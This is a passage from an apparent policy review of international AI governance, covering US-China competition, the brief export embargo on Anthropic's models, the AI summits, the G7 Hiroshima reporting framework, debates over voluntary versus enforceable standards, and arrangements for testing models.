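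More broadly, Chan argued that the two countries want different things from AI. Some Chinese companies talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but Chinese policymakers care more about getting AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. They also emphasize robots, where China's manufacturing gives it an advantage. The Chinese company Unitree reported making more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

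Chinese companies have also won many users by releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Alibaba's Qwen models have overtaken Meta's Llama in popularity, and Airbnb uses Qwen for much of its customer service. In the July 2026 video *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, Chan described the field of open models as "overwhelmingly dominated" by Chinese companies. A chip ban does little to stop this spread, because users run the models on their own hardware.

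Chan recommended keeping the controls but putting most of the effort into problems at home. He said the United States needed more open models of its own, computing power for university researchers, and electricity for its data centers. China had added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Chan also wanted the two governments to consider common safety procedures, since a criminal could split a task between American and Chinese models to avoid detection by the companies that run them.

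### The embargo on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the Trump administration applied export controls to American AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that the controls would cover providing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to anyone abroad or to foreigners inside the United States. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said another company had claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 entirely. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, less than three weeks later.

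The administration also had a program to promote American AI abroad, from chips to finished applications. Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the administration had undermined this program. Foreign governments already worried about depending on American technology, and now they had seen Washington cut them off without warning.

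Kerry had seen something similar in 2013, when he was acting secretary of commerce. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about American surveillance that named several internet companies. President Obama assured the public that the program did not apply to US citizens, but this alarmed people in other countries. Kerry pushed the White House to consider the damage to business, and the government later declassified many documents and added safeguards. European distrust persisted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

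The embargo was much shorter than the surveillance, and its commercial effects are harder to see. Kerry noted that 46 countries were publicly funding about 135 AI projects of their own, but many of those plans must have predated the embargo. Still, others reached the same conclusion. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who had argued that DeepSeek did not invalidate chip controls, condemned the embargo in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes fears abroad of an American "kill switch".

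Kerry wanted Washington to review advanced models with its allies, through the G7 and the international network of AI safety institutes. He also asked Congress for a law on AI safety, privacy and transparency, arguing that foreign customers need reasons to trust American products. He did not expect other countries to become fully independent in AI. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a February 2026 report by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, favored managing dependence on other countries because no country, including the United States and China, can build AI entirely alone.

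### Two rival coalitions

China and the United States were both recruiting partners by the summer of 2026. At a conference in Shanghai that July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Chinese officials present the organization as a way to help countries build their own AI capabilities.

The American initiative, Pax Silica, started in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration on securing supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten more partners joined in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. They included the EU and the Netherlands, which is important to the chip controls because ASML is Dutch. One early project is a system that would speed up shipments of chips and minerals by verifying their origin, starting with a trial in Panama's ports.

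Participants in a July meeting of Kerry's forum, whose remarks Tanner and colleagues summarized without names, were unimpressed by both the Chinese organization and Pax Silica. They saw the Chinese organization as largely for show, with no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments. Some suggested that China was doing more for other countries by releasing open models. Several could not tell what Pax Silica offered, since it had no public plan and little money for its ambitions. After the Fable 5 episode, many of its signatories wanted assurances that they would keep access to the best American models. Some companies were using both American and Chinese models, or turning to Chinese ones when American ones were unavailable or too expensive.

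## Did contributors think voluntary international agreements could work?

Most contributors thought voluntary agreements could do some good, but they disagreed about how much. Cameron Kerry and his co-authors saw voluntary cooperation among many linked groups as the most practical way for governments to keep up with AI. Tom Wheeler thought companies would treat any standard as a suggestion unless somebody could enforce it. Sacha Alanoca and Chinasa Okolo were more concerned about who shaped the agreements.

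### The case for many forums

By early 2025, governments could discuss AI in many international forums. UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had each adopted ethical principles. The G7 had a code of conduct, the Council of Europe had a treaty, and the UN was planning a scientific panel. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three founders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, had proposed putting one body in charge, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

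Kerry, Meltzer, Andrea Renda and Andrew Wyckoff called this premature in the Brookings paper *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025). They compared AI governance with the internet, which has no central governing body. A loose collection of organizations maintains the technical standards that let networks exchange data, and governments play a limited part. If one connection fails, data takes another route. They argued that a system of many forums would be similarly resilient, because work that stalled in one forum could continue in another.

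They also expected small groups to move faster. Within about a year of ChatGPT's release, the G7 had produced its code, companies had made promises to the White House, and the first AI summit had issued a declaration. Small groups can also pass their work on to larger ones. In 2016 Japan proposed that G7 ministers study AI, and the OECD took over the project. The OECD adopted its principles in 2019. Eventually 44 countries accepted them, and the G20 based a declaration on them.

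The UN, by contrast, has to find common ground between the United States and China. Each country had supported the other's General Assembly resolution on AI, but their direct cooperation focused mostly on avoiding accidental conflict involving autonomous weapons. The authors still wanted the UN to organize help for countries that lack the infrastructure and skills to use AI.

They acknowledged some problems with the comparison. AI raises far more public policy questions than the technical management of the internet does. The internet also spread harmful information, and engineers had to add much of its security and privacy protection later. The G7 is a small and wealthy group, so its agreements need wider support to be legitimate.

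A more serious problem is that an AI company can ignore a code of conduct and still sell its model, whereas a network that ignores internet standards cannot connect to the others. Having many forums also favors governments and companies that can afford to send experts to all of them.

### The Hiroshima process

The G7's work on generative AI was one of the authors' main examples. Japan launched the Hiroshima process in 2023, when it held the G7 presidency. The United States and the EU agreed to develop a code of conduct. Late that year, the G7 adopted principles and a code based on the promises that AI companies had made to the White House in July. Another 49 governments later joined a "Friends Group" that supports the code.

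The code set out what companies should do but gave outsiders no regular way to check whether they were doing it. The OECD therefore developed a reporting framework, tested it in 2024 and launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Companies that volunteer publish reports on how they follow the code.

Researchers at Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, examined the first reports and recommended improvements. Elham Tabassi described the main difficulty in the TechTank episode *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). There is broad agreement that developers should share information about their training data, their models' limitations and risks, and how they ran their tests and what they learned. There is much less agreement on exactly what to disclose, how much detail each audience needs and what format to use. Without a common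 format, a buyer who reads reports from two companies may be unable to compare their models.

In March 2026, Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* reported that a second version of the framework would include some of these recommendations. The update came out in May, around a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. According to Tanner and colleagues, it draws on more data sources and accompanies an effort to get more organizations to use the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents. Without common categories, one company might record a chatbot's dangerous medical advice as a safety incident while another records it as a customer complaint.

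G7 leaders met in Évian, France, a few weeks later, and their texts did not mention the process. This does not mean they rejected it, and the OECD can continue its work without them. But companies have less reason to file careful reports if heads of government seem to have lost interest.

### The summits move from safety to deployment

The AI summits began with a small meeting about risk at Bletchley Park in 2023. China signed the declaration there along with 27 other countries, but it did not sign the next one, in Seoul. The Paris summit in 2025 had a much broader agenda, and the United States declined to sign its statement. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was mainly about how to put AI to use.

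Kerry and Tabassi discussed this change with Brooke Tanner on the podcast shortly before the summit, and both largely welcomed it. Kerry called the existential risks discussed at Bletchley important but "somewhat abstract". He said many countries were more interested in dealing with immediate problems and getting access to the technology. Tabassi said the Bletchley meeting had been necessary to establish that AI carries shared risks, but that a focus on impact would lead policymakers to ask more practical questions, such as whether AI was improving health care or helping farmers get credit.

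Kerry also worried that countries might fragment AI by each trying to build as much of it as possible at home. He hoped they would make their systems and rules interoperable, meaning able to work together without being identical.

The summit produced the Delhi Declaration, which the United States endorsed along with China, the EU and all the other G7 countries. The declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. At the summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The Brookings account described the endorsement as a possible sign that the Trump administration would accept informal cooperation. That may be right, but the endorsement is weak evidence because it committed the administration to very little.

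Tabassi suggested that a better way to judge a summit is by what continues after it ends. She would look for lasting working groups, shared evaluations, money, and a continuing role for developing countries in technical work.

### Who is responsible when AI causes harm?

Tabassi described three ways policymakers are trying to assign responsibility across borders, for example when a hospital in Kenya uses a diagnostic tool that a French company built on an American model and the tool misses a tumor.

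The first approach puts the main responsibility on the deployer, in this case the hospital, which is closest to the patients and knows how its doctors use the tool. However, the hospital probably cannot inspect the American model.

The second puts basic duties on the developer of the underlying model, because everything else depends on it. The American company would have to test the model, add safeguards and disclose certain information before release. But it could not anticipate every use, and might never have heard of the French tool.

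The third relies on shared standards. If Kenya and France recognized the same tests, a certificate issued in France could be valid in Kenya, and the French company would not have to repeat the tests. Shared standards would help the hospital choose a reliable tool, but they would not settle who should compensate the patient.

All three approaches require detailed standards that mostly do not exist yet. Tabassi said there were plenty of high-level principles and a lot of technical research, but the operational standards that should connect them were "quite underdeveloped". She wanted standards for testing models and reporting on them, and also for deploying them, since many failures come from how an organization uses them. A hospital might have an accurate tool but no rule about who checks its results. She added that countries have very few ways to hold anyone accountable across borders, and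 that most enforcement is still national.

### What did the summits lose?

Alanoca, a co-founder of the Stanford Critical AI Group, and Okolo were less impressed by the New Delhi summit. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026), they gave the official attendance as 600,000, compared with about 100 at Bletchley and more than 1,000 in Paris. The other Brookings account put attendance at 300,000. By either figure, it was by far the largest of the summits, and it was the first open to people without an invitation.

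But many of them had little influence on the discussions. When the heads of the big technology companies appeared on the fourth day, civil society organizations were absent from the main sessions. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, criticized this during the summit's only all-women panel. The organizers had scheduled that panel for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. The summit also coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

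Alanoca and Okolo argued that companies can define the terms of the debate when no critics are present. At the summit, Altman played down AI's energy use by remarking that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human." The word "sovereignty" can also lose its meaning if a government runs public services on a company's closed model and calls the result sovereign AI, even though the government cannot audit the model and the company controls the price and the safeguards.

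Kerry and Tabassi had seen the same change of subject as a response to what developing countries wanted, while Alanoca and Okolo saw it as a retreat from governance in favor of promoting national AI companies. Both descriptions fit the summit, because a government can want better health care for its citizens and more business for its companies. But the critique weakens the case for having many forums, which depends partly on civil society and academic experts informing governments. Kerry and his co-authors also wanted broader participation, and the New Delhi summit showed that open attendance does not guarantee it.

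The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027. Alanoca and Okolo want civil society groups to help design the agenda. They also want dates that suit people from different regions and support for participants who would struggle with visas or the high cost of visiting Geneva. These changes could improve the discussion, but governments could still ignore whatever they signed.

### Wheeler's case for enforcement

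At a lunch during the Évian summit, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a US-led coalition to set international AI standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic reportedly wanted the coalition to exclude China. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a standards body that would work closely with other democracies.

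Two weeks later, in a Brookings piece, Wheeler advised the G7 to accept the offer with two changes. Governments and civil society would have to help write the standards, and the standards would have to be enforceable.

Wheeler understood why the companies wanted one set of rules, since conflicting national laws would break up their market. But industry standards usually deal with technical matters, such as how a model connects to outside tools, and he wanted standards for the companies' behavior as well. These might require a company to let independent developers connect their applications to its models, give those developers access to computing power, and submit to audits of its conduct. He thought a purely technical process would solve the companies' problem while giving governments "cover to appear to be doing something".

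Wheeler took his models from finance. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and countries that fall short risk being blacklisted. He also cited the Basel Committee, whose Basel III rules require banks to hold enough capital to survive losses. Central bankers founded the committee in 1974, although Wheeler wrote that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis. Only the Basel III rules came after the crisis.

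The mistake does not affect his main point, but the examples also support part of Kerry's case. Neither body can make law. Basel III works because national regulators impose it on banks, and the blacklist works because foreign banks become wary of dealing with a listed country. International standards can therefore work without a world regulator, as long as somebody punishes those who ignore them. National regulators already had that power over banks, but the United States has no equivalent for AI. Wheeler and Bill Baer had complained in a Brookings piece in April that without action, "accountability is voluntary".

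### The "morally binding" pact

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described a four-point plan centered on independent audits and strong internal controls. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported that calls for tighter limits on powerful AI were growing.

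In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the accord let the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had already stated his general position that month in the title of another Brookings commentary, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

This is a strong objection even though the pact includes independent audits. An independent audit can still reveal little if the company chooses the auditor, limits what the auditor may examine and keeps the findings private. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published shortly before the signing, took up the similar problem of ensuring that outside evaluators produce useful results once companies have agreed to give them access.

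### How far apart are they?

Wheeler disagrees with Kerry and his co-authors less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Kerry and his co-authors mainly argued against putting one organization in charge, and Wheeler did not ask for a world AI agency. Both sides would start with the G7, rely heavily on standards and include civil society. Kerry and his co-authors also wanted some binding rules. Their network includes the Council of Europe's treaty and the EU AI Act, and Kerry has separately called for an American AI law.

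Contributors disagree about the value of a voluntary agreement by itself. The network authors see it as a useful early step that governments can take while the technology is changing quickly, and that other forums can build on later. Wheeler thinks it can displace real rules. The Hiroshima process partly supports each view. In three years it went from a code to public reports and then to a revised framework without any new law, but companies can still decline to report.

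### The UN dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. It was the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society, and it received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments' top priority was getting help to build their own AI capabilities, while most other groups prioritized safety. The same division had appeared throughout the summits.

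A panel of 40 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, estimated in its first report that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The panel also warned that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. It made no policy recommendations, because its leaders thought making them would politicize its scientific work.

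Tanner and colleagues reported that participants in a July meeting of Kerry's Forum for Cooperation on AI had mixed opinions of the dialogue. Several were encouraged, and some saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to influence global AI governance. Others found the discussion too abstract. The General Assembly has authorized only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027, although the panel has a three-year term. One speaker thought the UN could best serve by coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks. Kerry and his co-authors had recommended something similar, but the speaker's comment is not independent support for their view because it came from a meeting of their own forum.

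### Who tests the models?

Companies' promises about safety are hard to check unless outsiders can test their models. China and the EU require certain assessments by law, while the United States relies on agreements with companies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

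Trump's June 2026 order on early access to advanced models complicated the American system. It put the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead, made NIST an adviser, and did not directly mention testing. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new arrangement would connect with the center's work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that no single American institution was clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release. It described a similar problem in China, where responsibility is spread across many agencies.

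Cooperation among the testing institutes has gone somewhat better. Nine countries and the EU belong to an international network that began in 2024. The United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya are members, but China is not. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Tabassi had found this kind of practical work missing, and a small group of governments produced it without a treaty.

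Participants in the July forum generally agreed that the world also needs independent evaluators outside these government institutes. Several wanted testing to continue after a model's release, because its behavior and uses can change. They also complained that outsiders see little of how companies manage risks internally, beyond what the companies choose to publish.

Incident reports could fill part of that gap, but only if jurisdictions define an incident in the same way. California's SB 53 already provides for public reporting on four categories of risk, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions.
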